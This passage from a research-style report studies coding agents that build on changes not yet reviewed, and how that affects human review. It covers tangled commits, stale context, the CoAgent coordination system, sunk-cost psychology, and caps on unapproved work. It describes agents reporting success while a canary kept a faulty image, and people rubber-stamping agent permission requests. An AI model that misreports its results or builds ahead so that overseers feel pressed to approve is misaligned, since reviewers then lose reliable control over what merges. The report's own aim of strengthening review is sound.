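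*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes conflicts in the text, in the build and in the program's behaviour. Merging tools report only text conflicts. A build conflict appears when the combined code fails to compile, but code with a behaviour conflict can merge and compile without error. *RefFilter* (2025) describes behaviour conflicts as changes that are correct on their own but cause unintended behaviour together.

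Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give an example of two edits that Git can separate, although the program needs both or neither to run. The program has a list of storage systems and a setting that selects the default. At first, the list contains only "local", which is also the default. One edit replaces "local" in the list with "sqlite", and the other makes "sqlite" the default. With only the first edit, the program fails to start because it looks for "local", which is no longer in the list. With only the second, it looks for "sqlite", which isn't in the list yet. A reviewer therefore can't reject one edit and keep the other without breaking the program. A third edit in the same patch changes how much the program logs, and a reviewer can keep or reject it separately.

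Such dependencies are common in agents' work. Jiang and colleagues split each of 131 large patches by Claude Opus 4.6 into a series of smaller changes, using four existing methods and their own, RucTangle. With the existing methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the series contained at least one version that didn't run. RucTangle checks the program after every step. If a check fails, it reorders the steps, then has an agent regroup them, then merges neighbouring steps that don't work separately. Every version in its series ran, and the median series had eight steps. A version counted as running if the testing tool could load the project's tests, so it could still behave wrongly.

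No tool can find every dependency of this kind. Herzig and Zeller note in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* that it is undecidable whether two code changes are unrelated, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. Tools have to rely on clues, such as whether two edits use the same variable or whether developers have often changed the two files together.

### What agents have read and written down

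An agent's context is the text its model works from, including the instructions, earlier steps and the files it has opened. If someone corrects a file after the agent has read it, the old version stays in the context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

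In a test with 40 questions, Liu and colleagues planted a false fact in a document, let the agent read it and immediately restored the original. This resembles a reviewer correcting a base change after an agent has started building on it. Agents answered 15 to 24 questions correctly, depending on the model. An alert that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. When agents had to use a tool that showed the exact correction before answering, they answered 31 to 38 correctly but used at least 60% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

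Liu and colleagues propose Concord, a system that records which file each piece of context came from. When the file changes, Concord updates the old text, or removes it and tells the agent to reread the file. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But the test was artificial, because agents couldn't run any code that might have exposed the error. Concord also tracks only what tools returned, not the conclusions an agent has since drawn.

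Some agents also save conclusions in notes for later tasks. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a supply-chain assistant that stored its answers to yes-or-no questions. When the researchers corrected a source fact but left an outdated conclusion in the notes, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly. Removing that conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

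Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. Suppose a clinic opens on Saturdays if either of two doctors is available, and the notes list both as available. If one of them turns out to be away, the conclusion that the clinic opens is still right. Redoing everything that used the corrected fact would therefore waste a lot of work.

Chae and colleagues asked a model to record only the facts that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these records from a corrected fact led to only half of the conclusions that depended on it, but to at least 95% of those that were now wrong. Randomly chosen records of the same size led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones. How much repair work this saves depends on the task. In a second test, each answer required every fact in a series of lookups, so almost everything that depended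 on a corrected fact needed repair. The clinic's interface and page look more like the second test, since each needs the layer below it.

Selective repair requires a record of what the agent used, and most of that record may be missing. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that tracks which shared data agents read, could observe only 26.1% of the reads in one workload.

### Messages and payments

Reverting the clinic's table doesn't recall the reminders patients have already received, and a correction may come too late for those who have arranged time off work for the wrong hour. Similarly, refunding a payment adds a second transaction and leaves the first in the records. Agents can avoid this problem by waiting for approval before taking actions like these.

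### Tangled changes

Edits that don't depend on each other can also be hard to separate if they arrive in one submission. Researchers call a submission tangled if it mixes edits with different purposes, such as a bug fix and an unrelated clean-up. If the reviewer rejects the clean-up, the bug fix has to wait until someone separates the two.

Tangling was common before coding agents existed. Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 changes in five Java projects. All the changes were linked to a bug report or another request. Depending on the project, 6% to 12% were tangled, and 73% of the tangled changes combined just two tasks. Among bug fixes, the share was 7% to 20%, and the extended study, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, reports the same range. These are minimum figures, because Herzig and Zeller left a change unclassified if they had any doubt about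 it. They classified only 983 changes. Of these, 564 were tangled, but that share can't be extended to all changes, because a message such as "also contains some cleanup" makes a tangled change easier to recognise than a clean one.

Estimates of how much unrelated work is mixed into bug fixes also depend on what counts as unrelated. In *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four people labeled each line of a set of bug fixes. Only 17% to 32% of all the changes helped to fix the bug, but the share was at least 66% in the files that make up the program itself. Much of the rest was therefore in other files, such as tests, which a team would usually want to keep with the fix.

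Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of merged pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of those that developers wrote without it. But the most common combinations combined tests with a feature, a clean-up or a bug fix, and separating code from its tests would rarely help a reviewer.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, found less tangling in agents' work than in people's. In patches for Java problems where none was requested, refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, appeared in 21.43% of agents' patches and 36.72% of human ones. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and each had a single, clearly described problem to solve, whereas a developer using Claude Code may ask for several things at once. But in one extreme case, an agent that had to delete three lines of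 unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

Separating tangled edits by hand is slow. In *D-Diff*, Muto, Ueno and Hayashi (2026) timed eight people moving edits between two consecutive changes to a single file. The median time was 530 seconds with ordinary tools and 230 seconds with an editor that showed both changes side by side. The clinic's edits would span several files, which neither figure covers.

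### Does splitting a change improve the review?

The evidence that splitting a change helps reviewers find faults is weak. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes a controlled experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small video game. The changes gave one of the enemies new behaviour and moved some shared code, and they contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for the new behaviour and one for the moved code.

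| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

The only significant difference in these results was in false alarms. Reviewers of the split version did not understand the purpose of the changes any better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a difference of five false alarms is weak evidence. The changes were also much shorter than the patches agents often submit. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which students completed review tasks better with separated changes, in about the same time.

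Splitting may help more with repairs. Jiang and colleagues collected 453 agent-written patches that had made passing tests fail, and asked other agents to repair them. Some agents also received the patch split into smaller steps, with a note of which step had probably caused the failure. This raised the success rate from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four further models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. Some of the gain may come from the note rather than the splitting.

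None of these experiments measured the main benefit for a chain, which is that a reviewer can reject one part and keep the rest.

### Two agents and a faulty server image

Two separate, well-defined tasks can still depend on each other if one agent reads what another is about to change. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an example in *CoAgent* on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs the programs behind an online service. Each program starts from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A faulty update had left three programs, including one called geo, with the wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected program, while Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a second copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic as a trial.

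Agent A listed the running programs and found the three with the wrong image. After 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still faulty, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three programs on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. It wasn't receiving traffic yet, so nothing raised an alarm.

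This couldn't have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If A had finished first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary along with the other faulty programs. The problem arose because B relied on something it had read before A changed it. Giving the agents separate things to change wouldn't have helped, because A was already editing existing programs while B created a new one.

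Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, since each step was reasonable given what the agent had seen. This is debatable, because Agent A's final check listed the canary, but A decided that the canary wasn't part of the incident and didn't repair its image.

### Notification and repair in CoAgent

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, lets agents work at the same time but makes the result match that of running them in a fixed order. Suppose agent A comes before agent B in that order. Every tool declares what it reads and changes, so CoAgent can record that B has read geo's image. If A then changes the image, CoAgent adds a message with the new value to B's context. B handles the message at its next step, and neither agent has to stop.

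B then judges whether the change affects its plan. Often it doesn't, for instance when another agent has only added a line to a log that B read earlier. If the change does affect the plan, B redoes only the steps that relied on the old value. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary example with CoAgent, B read the image again, saw that nothing else in its work depended on the old image, and replaced the canary's image with a single command, leaving the rest of the canary's configuration unchanged. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change.

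Messages go only from earlier agents to later ones. A doesn't need a message about the canary because, in this order, the canary wouldn't exist until A had finished. Without an order, agents could keep correcting each other forever. For example, if one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x, each correction prompts another. With an order, the first agent calculates x once and the second adjusts y to match.

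Agents change the live system directly, so an earlier agent's change can arrive after a later agent has changed the same thing. CoAgent then undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and restores the intended order. Before a tool acts, it saves what it needs to reverse the change, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent delays them until all earlier agents have committed.

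### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five server-maintenance tasks from existing benchmarks. They paired each with a second task designed to conflict with it, and ran every pair ten times under each policy. The table gives speed and token use relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Policy | Canary example | Canary's final image | Mean speed, ten workloads | Mean token cost, ten workloads |
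|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Faulty | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct | 1.04 | Above 1 |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 seconds | Correct | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Agents without coordination were fast, but only 13% of their runs ended correctly. Locks removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel. Agents tend to read widely before they act, which led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run.

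Abort-and-retry was slower than not working in parallel. It averaged 0.95 aborts per run, and each abort discarded everything the agent had done. In the canary example, agent B lost about 32 seconds of work to correct a single value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATCC*, found similarly large losses among agents that book flights through a database, where a single abort could waste up to 100,300 tokens.

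These workloads are a hard test for abort-and-retry because every pair contains a conflict. Abort-and-retry would discard much less work when conflicts are rare, as Kung and Robinson's index example suggests. The experiment also used only two agents at a time, so it doesn't show how well CoAgent would work with dozens.

### When an agent misjudges a notification

CoAgent guarantees a correct order only under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to complete its task when working alone. It must act only through tools that declare what they read and change. When a notification arrives, the agent must correctly judge whether it matters and repair everything it affects.

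The second assumption rules out free use of the command line, which most coding agents rely on, so Lyu and colleagues added another agent that builds suitable tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 server-maintenance tasks. Twelve of those tools made changes, and all 12 came with a working way to undo them.

The third assumption failed in five of 100 runs because an agent received the notification but misjudged its relevance. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might do better. But at this error rate, if misjudgements are independent and a correction affects ten later changes, the chance that agents judge all ten correctly is again only about 60%.

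### From conflicts between agents to rejected changes

CoAgent resolves conflicts between agents whose tasks are both wanted. It doesn't deal with a person rejecting one of the tasks. In the canary example, agent B received a correct image to replace the faulty one, but a rejected change, such as the clinic's table, may have no replacement.

A request for revision is much closer to what CoAgent handles. If the reviewer asks for time zones in the table, a similar system could send the exact change to the agent that wrote the interface, which could then look for affected code. Sherlock's text comparison couldn't show whether later code was still valid after a correction, but an agent that understands the code might be able to work this out. The experiment with Concord suggests that the message should contain the correction itself, since agents often ignored a plain alert.

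When an agent commits, CoAgent deletes the information it needs to reverse the agent's changes, but a reviewer may reject a change hours or days after the agent has finished. To support review, the team would also have to keep that information, along with a record of what each agent read, until the reviewer decides.

Someone would still have to check the agents' judgements. If an agent wrongly decides that a correction doesn't affect its work, it changes nothing, so the reviewer has no new diff to read.

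## Does waiting work push reviewers towards approval?

A reviewer may hesitate to reject a change if the work built on it would be hard to repair, and the more such work there is, the more doubt the reviewer may tolerate. This can be sensible, because rejection may cause hours of rework. But a reviewer may also approve a doubtful change because throwing away finished work feels wasteful.

### How much doubt justifies a rejection?

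A simple decision rule with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the reviewer of the clinic's appointments table suspects a fault but isn't sure. If the table is faulty and the reviewer approves it, the clinic will later spend 40 hours finding and repairing the damage. If the reviewer rejects it, the agent spends one hour writing it again, whether or not the suspicion was right. If q is the probability of a fault, approving leads to an average of 40q hours of work, and rejecting leads to one hour. Rejecting therefore takes less time on average when q is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

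Now suppose the agent has already built the interface and the page, and a rejection would mean redoing eight hours of that work. Rejecting now costs nine hours, so it pays only when q is above 9/40, or 22.5%. In general, if a missed fault costs F hours, rewriting the change costs R hours and redoing the downstream work costs D hours, rejecting is cheaper when:

q > (R + D)/F

| Downstream work to redo | Rejecting pays if the chance of a fault is above |
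|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 4 hours | 12.5% |
| 8 hours | 22.5% |
| 20 hours | 52.5% |
| 39 hours | 100% |

A reviewer who thinks a table has a 10% chance of being faulty should reject it if no work depends on it, but approve it if eight hours of work do. If 39 hours of work depend on it, approving is no worse than rejecting, even if the table is certain to be faulty.

The rule uses a fixed value for F, the time lost to a missed fault, but that time usually grows as more work is built on the fault. If every hour of downstream work adds two hours to the later repair, F rises from 40 to 56 hours and the threshold falls from 22.5% to about 16%. The threshold would stay at 2.5% only if each downstream hour added 40 hours to the repair. It also falls if the agent can keep some of the downstream work after a rejection.

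### Future rework and hours already spent

The eight hours in the rule are the hours someone would have to work after a rejection, not the hours the agent has already worked, although the two numbers may be equal. No decision can recover the hours already worked, so they shouldn't affect the choice.

The time an agent spent building on a result can differ widely from the time needed for rework if the result is rejected. If the agent spent eight hours on the clinic's page but could connect it to the existing calendar in ten minutes, rejecting the table would cause almost no rework. The reviewer should then apply a threshold close to 2.5%, however long the page took to write. But a page written in ten minutes might take a day to adapt if three other teams have started using it.

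The cost of future rework also depends on whether a person or an agent does it. Suppose an hour of a person's time costs as much as 20 hours of an agent's, and a person does the 40 hours of repair and the one hour of rewriting. The eight agent hours then count as 0.4 of a person's hours, and the threshold is 3.5% instead of 22.5%. If colleagues have already read the eight downstream changes and would need half an hour to read each new version, the threshold rises to 13.5%. Cheap agents should therefore make it easier to reject a change, provided that nobody has spent much time reading the changes built on it.

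Finished downstream work can also be evidence about the table. If the interface and the page both work, the table is somewhat less likely to have an obvious fault, so a reviewer can reasonably lower q. But this evidence is weak if the same agent based all three changes on the same assumption, as in the time-zone example.

### Who creates the cost of rejection?

Even a reviewer who ignores sunk costs may approve more faults when agents work ahead. For example, 100 changes might each have a 10% chance of a fault. If the agent waits for each verdict, the reviewer should reject all 100, which loses the team 100 hours in total. If eight hours of downstream work rest on each change, rejecting them all would lose 900 hours. Approving them would lose 400 hours, because about ten faults would get through. The reviewer is right to approve, but the team loses 300 hours more than if the agent had waited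 and has about ten more faults in its main branch. A count of discarded changes would not show any of this, because the agent discards nothing.

The threshold can rise without the team deciding to accept more faults, because the agent writes quickly or the reviewer is late. If the agent makes one change an hour, increasing the review delay from eight hours to 20 raises the threshold from 22.5% to 52.5%. The reviewer can still reject the change, but doing so now means undoing more work.

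Some people have created sunk costs on purpose. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new power plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An agent can unintentionally put a reviewer in a similar position by starting the next task before the last one has been reviewed.

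### Experiments on sunk costs

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people continue with something because they have already spent time or money on it. They call this tendency the sunk-cost effect. Escalation of commitment is the broader tendency to persist with a failing course of action, for whatever reason.

In the best-known experiment by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined running an airline and deciding whether to fund the development of a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students (85%) chose to spend the remaining money on finishing it. When it hadn't started, only 10 of 60 (17%) chose to spend $1 million on it.

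This comparison doesn't completely isolate sunk costs. Students might have doubted that $1 million could buy a decent plane from scratch, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. But with that change, starting cost far more than finishing, so the future costs were no longer the same. The reviewer of a chain faces a similar mixture of work already done and work still to do.

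In a follow-up, students with the nearly finished plane were also more optimistic about the project, putting its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who hadn't started. If reviewers react the same way, downstream work could lower their estimate of q as well as raise the threshold, and a reviewer might then sincerely report having had few doubts.

A field study by Arkes and Blumer separates past from future costs better. A theatre sold season tickets for $15 but gave randomly chosen buyers a discount of $2 or $7. All the buyers could then see the same plays at no further cost. Those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average in the first half of the season, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. The sample had only 54 people, and the discount had no significant effect over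 the whole season, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

Later research supports the general effect. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 measurements from earlier studies and found an average effect of 0.496 standard deviations. For decisions about whether to continue a project, it was 0.443. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about two-thirds of people without one.

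The results varied widely between studies, though, and most studies used hypothetical scenarios. Only three samples were of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. Roth and colleagues also describe a computer game in which players sailed to islands and dug for treasure. When deciding whether to keep digging, the players mostly ignored what the voyage had cost. A professional reviewer with clear feedback might behave more like those players than like the students with the plane. But knowledge of economics didn't significantly reduce the effect in the combined data, so telling reviewers about sunk costs may not help much.

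### When the investment is someone else's

Reviewers usually haven't written the change or chosen to build on it. This matters because one explanation of escalation is that people want to justify their own earlier decisions. In a 1976 experiment, Staw asked business students to divide money between two parts of an imaginary company. Students who felt responsible for an investment that had gone badly put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded put into theirs.

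Attempts to repeat this result have had limited success. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. In the 2021 attempt, the 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The case that waiting work pushes reviewers towards approval would be weak if it depended on personal responsibility.

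People also respond to other people's investments. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish it, while only 2 of 37 (5%) wanted to start it. Olivola tested this more thoroughly in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, with eight experiments and 6,076 participants. People changed their choices because of what someone else had already invested. The effect was no stronger when they were close to that person or when the person could see what they chose.

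A reviewer might therefore avoid discarding a colleague's work even if the colleague would never know. None of these experiments involved an agent, so it is uncertain whether people feel the same about an agent's work. Eight hours of computing may seem less worth saving than a day of a colleague's work, although a colleague may have spent those hours directing the agent and reading what it wrote.

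Other people's opinions can add to the pressure. Umphres (2020), in a dissertation with 2,754 participants, found that observers rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they continued after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A reviewer who rejects the result at the base of a long chain of work may be right and still look less competent to colleagues.

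### Software projects that continue too long

The closest workplace evidence comes from whole software projects, where managers rather than reviewers decide whether to continue. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed auditors who monitor such projects and received 579 replies. Experienced auditors estimated that 30% to 40% of projects had continued after they should have been stopped or redirected. These projects went on for another 21 months on average.

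One example is California's child support system, which the state started in 1992 under a contract worth $75.5 million. It soon ran into cost overruns and political disputes. The state cancelled it in 1997, after spending $100 million directly.

Only 23% of the projects that continued too long were completed successfully, compared with 84% in a comparison group. This difference exaggerates the harm, because the researchers asked for comparison projects that had run smoothly. The survey also relied on auditors' judgement, often in hindsight, that a project should have stopped.

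Sunk costs may not be the main reason that managers continue. Keil and colleagues compared several explanations and found that closeness to completion best distinguished the two groups, classifying more than 70% of each correctly. They measured it by whether the manager had argued that the project was almost finished or had come too far to quit. This measure overlaps with sunk costs, and they dropped one of their two questions about sunk costs because the answers were so closely correlated with those about completion.

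The role of sunk costs is clearer in experiments. *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (Keil, Mixon and colleagues, 1994) found that high sunk costs may lead people to continue troubled software projects. *A cross-cultural study on escalation of commitment behavior in software projects* (Keil, Tan and colleagues, 2000) reported matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. The amount already spent and how risky people thought the project was both contributed significantly to their willingness to continue.

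An agent that works ahead can make a project look almost complete before anyone has checked the work it builds on. On Tuesday morning, the clinic's manager can already click through a working booking page. Rejecting the table may then feel like cancelling a nearly finished product, although the remaining work could include moving every appointment to another system. Software teams are prone to overestimating progress even without agents. Keil and colleagues mention projects that teams reported as 90% complete for half of their total duration.

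### How people approve agents' actions

The best recent figures on how carefully people supervise agents concern single actions rather than whole changes. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

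A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If 3% of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them all. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which commands should have been refused.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. At one point in each session, a request for permission showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous blocked 89% of the same commands.

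The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the study measured, and this could have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the study to support making the classifier the default. Still, the risk would be small only if most people were far more careful at work than in the experiment.

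The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Accumulated work may have made them more lenient, because a longer session has more work to protect, but habit and tiredness explain the drop at least as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many requests. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the number of requests and the amount of finished work rise together.

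Users are much stricter about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes before it starts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The agent hasn't yet built anything on these plans, so this also fits the idea that people reject more freely when doing so discards little work. But plans also differ from commands in that they show what the agent intends to do overall, users see fewer of them, and a user may reject one only to adjust a single step. Still, the figure shows that people who approve almost every command don't approve everything the agent proposes.

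AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and it recommends showing reviewers the reasoning and likely consequences along with the proposed action. This is advice rather than a measurement, but Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

Evidence about whole changes is less clear. At the company that He and colleagues studied, overloaded reviewers seem to have skipped some reviews and finished others more slowly, rather than approving everything quickly. The many agent-written changes that merge within six minutes don't show pressure from downstream work either, because an agent can't have built much on a change in that time.

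### Follow-up fixes and closer scrutiny

A reviewer who finds a fault can approve the change and ask for a correction in a later one. Suppose the clinic's reviewer knows that the table has a fault. Rejecting the table would take up nine hours, while a follow-up fix would take two. Approving it and fixing it afterwards saves seven hours if someone makes the fix promptly, but if nobody does, the fault will take up 40 hours. With these numbers, the follow-up is the better choice only if the chance that someone makes it is above about 82%. If nothing depended on the table, rejecting it would take one hour and would be better even if the follow-up were certain.

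A high approval rate for changes with a lot of downstream work could mean that reviewers are sensibly approving changes on the promise of follow-up fixes. To find out, one would have to check how many of the promised fixes were made.

Reviewers may also look harder at a change that supports a lot of other work, and the decision rule gives them a reason to. Suppose a closer reading would show for certain whether the table is faulty. If the chance of a fault is 10% and nothing has been built on the table, the reviewer could reject it without that reading, at the expense of one hour of rework. If the reviewer reads it first, only one table in ten needs rewriting, so the average rework falls to 6 minutes. The reading is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 54 minutes.

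With eight hours of downstream work, a reviewer who reads no further does best to approve, which loses four hours on average. Reading first reduces the average loss to 0.9 hours, not counting the reading itself, because the reviewer rejects only the faulty tables and loses nine hours on each. The reading is now worthwhile even if it takes three hours. The downstream work therefore makes immediate rejection too wasteful, but it also makes it more useful to check whether the doubt is justified.

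This doesn't hold for changes that the reviewer barely doubts. At a 2% chance of a fault, the reviewer would approve the table in either case. Eight hours of downstream work then reduce the time worth spending on a closer reading from 47 minutes to 37, because finding a fault would mean rejecting more work. Under this rule, an early error that looks harmless would get no extra attention. A reviewer with a long queue also may not have three hours for a doubtful change.

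In records of human review, doubts often lead to more discussion rather than immediate approval. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers in both projects could give a change positive or negative scores. On average, the projects eventually merged 71% of changes that received positive and negative scores of equal strength.

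Much of that agreement came after reviewers raised concerns and the code's authors dealt with them, for instance by revising the code or changing when it would merge. Disputed changes that merged involved one or two more reviewers than undisputed changes. In 70% of the disputed changes, the positive score came before the negative one. Hirao and colleagues suggest that reviewers may feel pressed to raise objections before a change merges, which would mean that an approval can prompt criticism as well as discourage it.

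The study didn't measure how much work depended on each change, so it can't show whether a long chain makes such disputes more or less likely. The Gerrit study of chains is more relevant, but the link it found between discussion of a base change and discussion of the changes built on it could reflect either careful reviewing or a cluster of difficult changes. Projects also still reject a considerable share of agents' pull requests.

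### Testing the effect directly

None of these studies varied how much work depended on a change and measured whether reviewers approved it. The claim that waiting work pushes reviewers towards approval is therefore based on a calculation, experiments on other kinds of investment, and evidence that people often approve agents' actions without enough care.

Existing review records can't easily show whether waiting work pushes reviewers towards approval. If reviewers approve base changes more often when a lot of work depends on them, this could be because developers build on changes they expect to pass. An agent might likewise get further ahead on a well-described task, where its base change is more likely to be right. The approval rate would then rise with the amount of downstream work even if reviewers never looked at that work.

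An experiment could avoid this problem by giving reviewers the same base change and randomly varying what they are told about the work built on it. Four versions would separate the effect of future rework from the effect of hours already spent. The last column uses the costs from the decision rule to show when a reviewer who ignores sunk costs should reject.

| What the reviewer learns | Hours already spent | Hours to redo after rejection | Reject above |
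|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the change | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| The work above took a day, but software can move it to a new base | 8 | 0 | 2.5% |
| The work above took minutes, but adapting it would take a day | Almost 0 | 8 | 22.5% |
| The work above took a day, and redoing it would take another | 8 | 8 | 22.5% |

If reviewers approved more often in the second version than in the first, they would be letting hours already spent influence their decisions. If they approved more often in the third version than in the first, that would show they were responding to future rework, which may be reasonable.

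Half of the reviewers in each version should receive a faulty change and half a sound one. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell a reviewer who has become more lenient from one who has become better at recognising good work. Reviewers should also estimate the chance of a fault before they decide, since downstream work might change that estimate as well as how much risk they accept. Reading times and comments would show whether they looked more closely.

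If downstream work raised the approval rate for faulty changes from 50% to 65%, the experiment would need about 170 reviews of the faulty change in each of its two versions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need experienced reviewers and real consequences, such as a payment that falls with every missed fault and every hour of unnecessary rework.

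## Which arrangements limit the losses?

A rejection can only invalidate work that an agent has built on unapproved results, so the most direct way to limit the loss is to limit how much the agent builds on them.

### A cap on unapproved changes

Suppose a team lets its agent start a change only if at most two of the changes it builds on still await a verdict. In the ten-change example, where each change takes an hour to write and eight hours to review, the agent writes changes 1 to 3 and then stops, because change 4 would build on three unreviewed changes. The verdict on change 1 arrives after nine hours. If it is an approval, the agent writes change 4, and the next two approvals let it write changes 5 and 6. If reviewers approve every change, the agent continues in batches of up to three every nine hours, and the last verdict arrives after 36 hours. It would arrive after 18 hours without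 a cap, and after 90 if the agent waited for each verdict before starting the next change.

A rejection now destroys at most two later changes instead of eight. Over the ten positions, the possible losses add up to 8 × 2 + 1 + 0 = 17 instead of 44. At 90% approval, the expected loss is 17 × 0.1/0.9, or about 1.9 changes, instead of 4.9.

| Unapproved changes allowed beneath new work | Hours if reviewers approve everything | Hours at 90% approval | Later changes discarded at 90% approval |
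|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent waits) | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 55 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 36 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 | 3.3 |
| No cap | 18 | 28 | 4.9 |

At 90% approval, a cap of two avoids about three-fifths of the discarded changes and keeps 57 of the 72 hours that working ahead saves. At 60% approval, it still loses about 11 later changes, down from 29. These figures come from the timeline model and depend on its assumptions. Nobody seems to have tested such a cap on agents' chains.

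A cap also makes rejection easier. With at most two hours of later work to redo, the approval threshold in the clinic example is 7.5% instead of 22.5%. The cap doesn't help with errors that reviewers miss, because an approved change no longer counts towards it.

### Other tasks during the wait

Under a cap of two, the agent writes for only ten of the 36 hours and can spend the rest on unrelated tasks. If it has three separate ten-change chains and writes three changes of each in turn, and reviewers approve everything, it finishes all three after 42 hours. Without a cap, working through them one after another takes 38 hours. The cap therefore hardly reduces the agent's output, but the first chain takes 36 hours instead of 18.

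With nine unrelated chains, the agent doesn't need to work ahead of review. It can write one change for each chain in turn, and by the time it returns to the first chain, that chain's change has been reviewed. Each chain takes 90 hours, but the agent is never idle, and no later work is lost if a change is rejected.

Many teams may not have nine tasks that are really unrelated. The two agents on the server cluster had separate jobs, yet a faulty image still passed from one job to the other. Switching tasks doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload either, since they still receive about one change an hour. This arrangement is also untested.

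### The base change first

If an agent has written a stack of ten changes overnight, a reviewer who starts at the bottom and stops at the first rejection reads 6.5 changes on average when each has a 90% chance of approval, and 2.5 when each has a 60% chance. A reviewer who starts at the top may read nine good changes before discovering that the base is wrong. Approving the upper changes early doesn't speed up the merge, because they have to wait for the base.

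The agent can also pause after the base change and carry on freely once a reviewer has approved it. In the ten-change example, this takes 26 hours instead of 18 if every change passes. The pause saves little work if faults are independent, lowering the expected loss at 90% approval only from 4.9 changes to 4.0. It saves much more work if a single misunderstanding spoils the whole chain, because the reviewer can catch it before the agent has written anything else. Sherlock's fault tests also support an early check, since faults in first steps did more harm than faults in middle ones.

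A reviewer with several chains to read could start with the base that has the most unapproved work built on it. But if longer chains get reviewed sooner, developers have a reason to build them, so a team that uses this order probably also needs to limit chain length.

### When an approval goes stale

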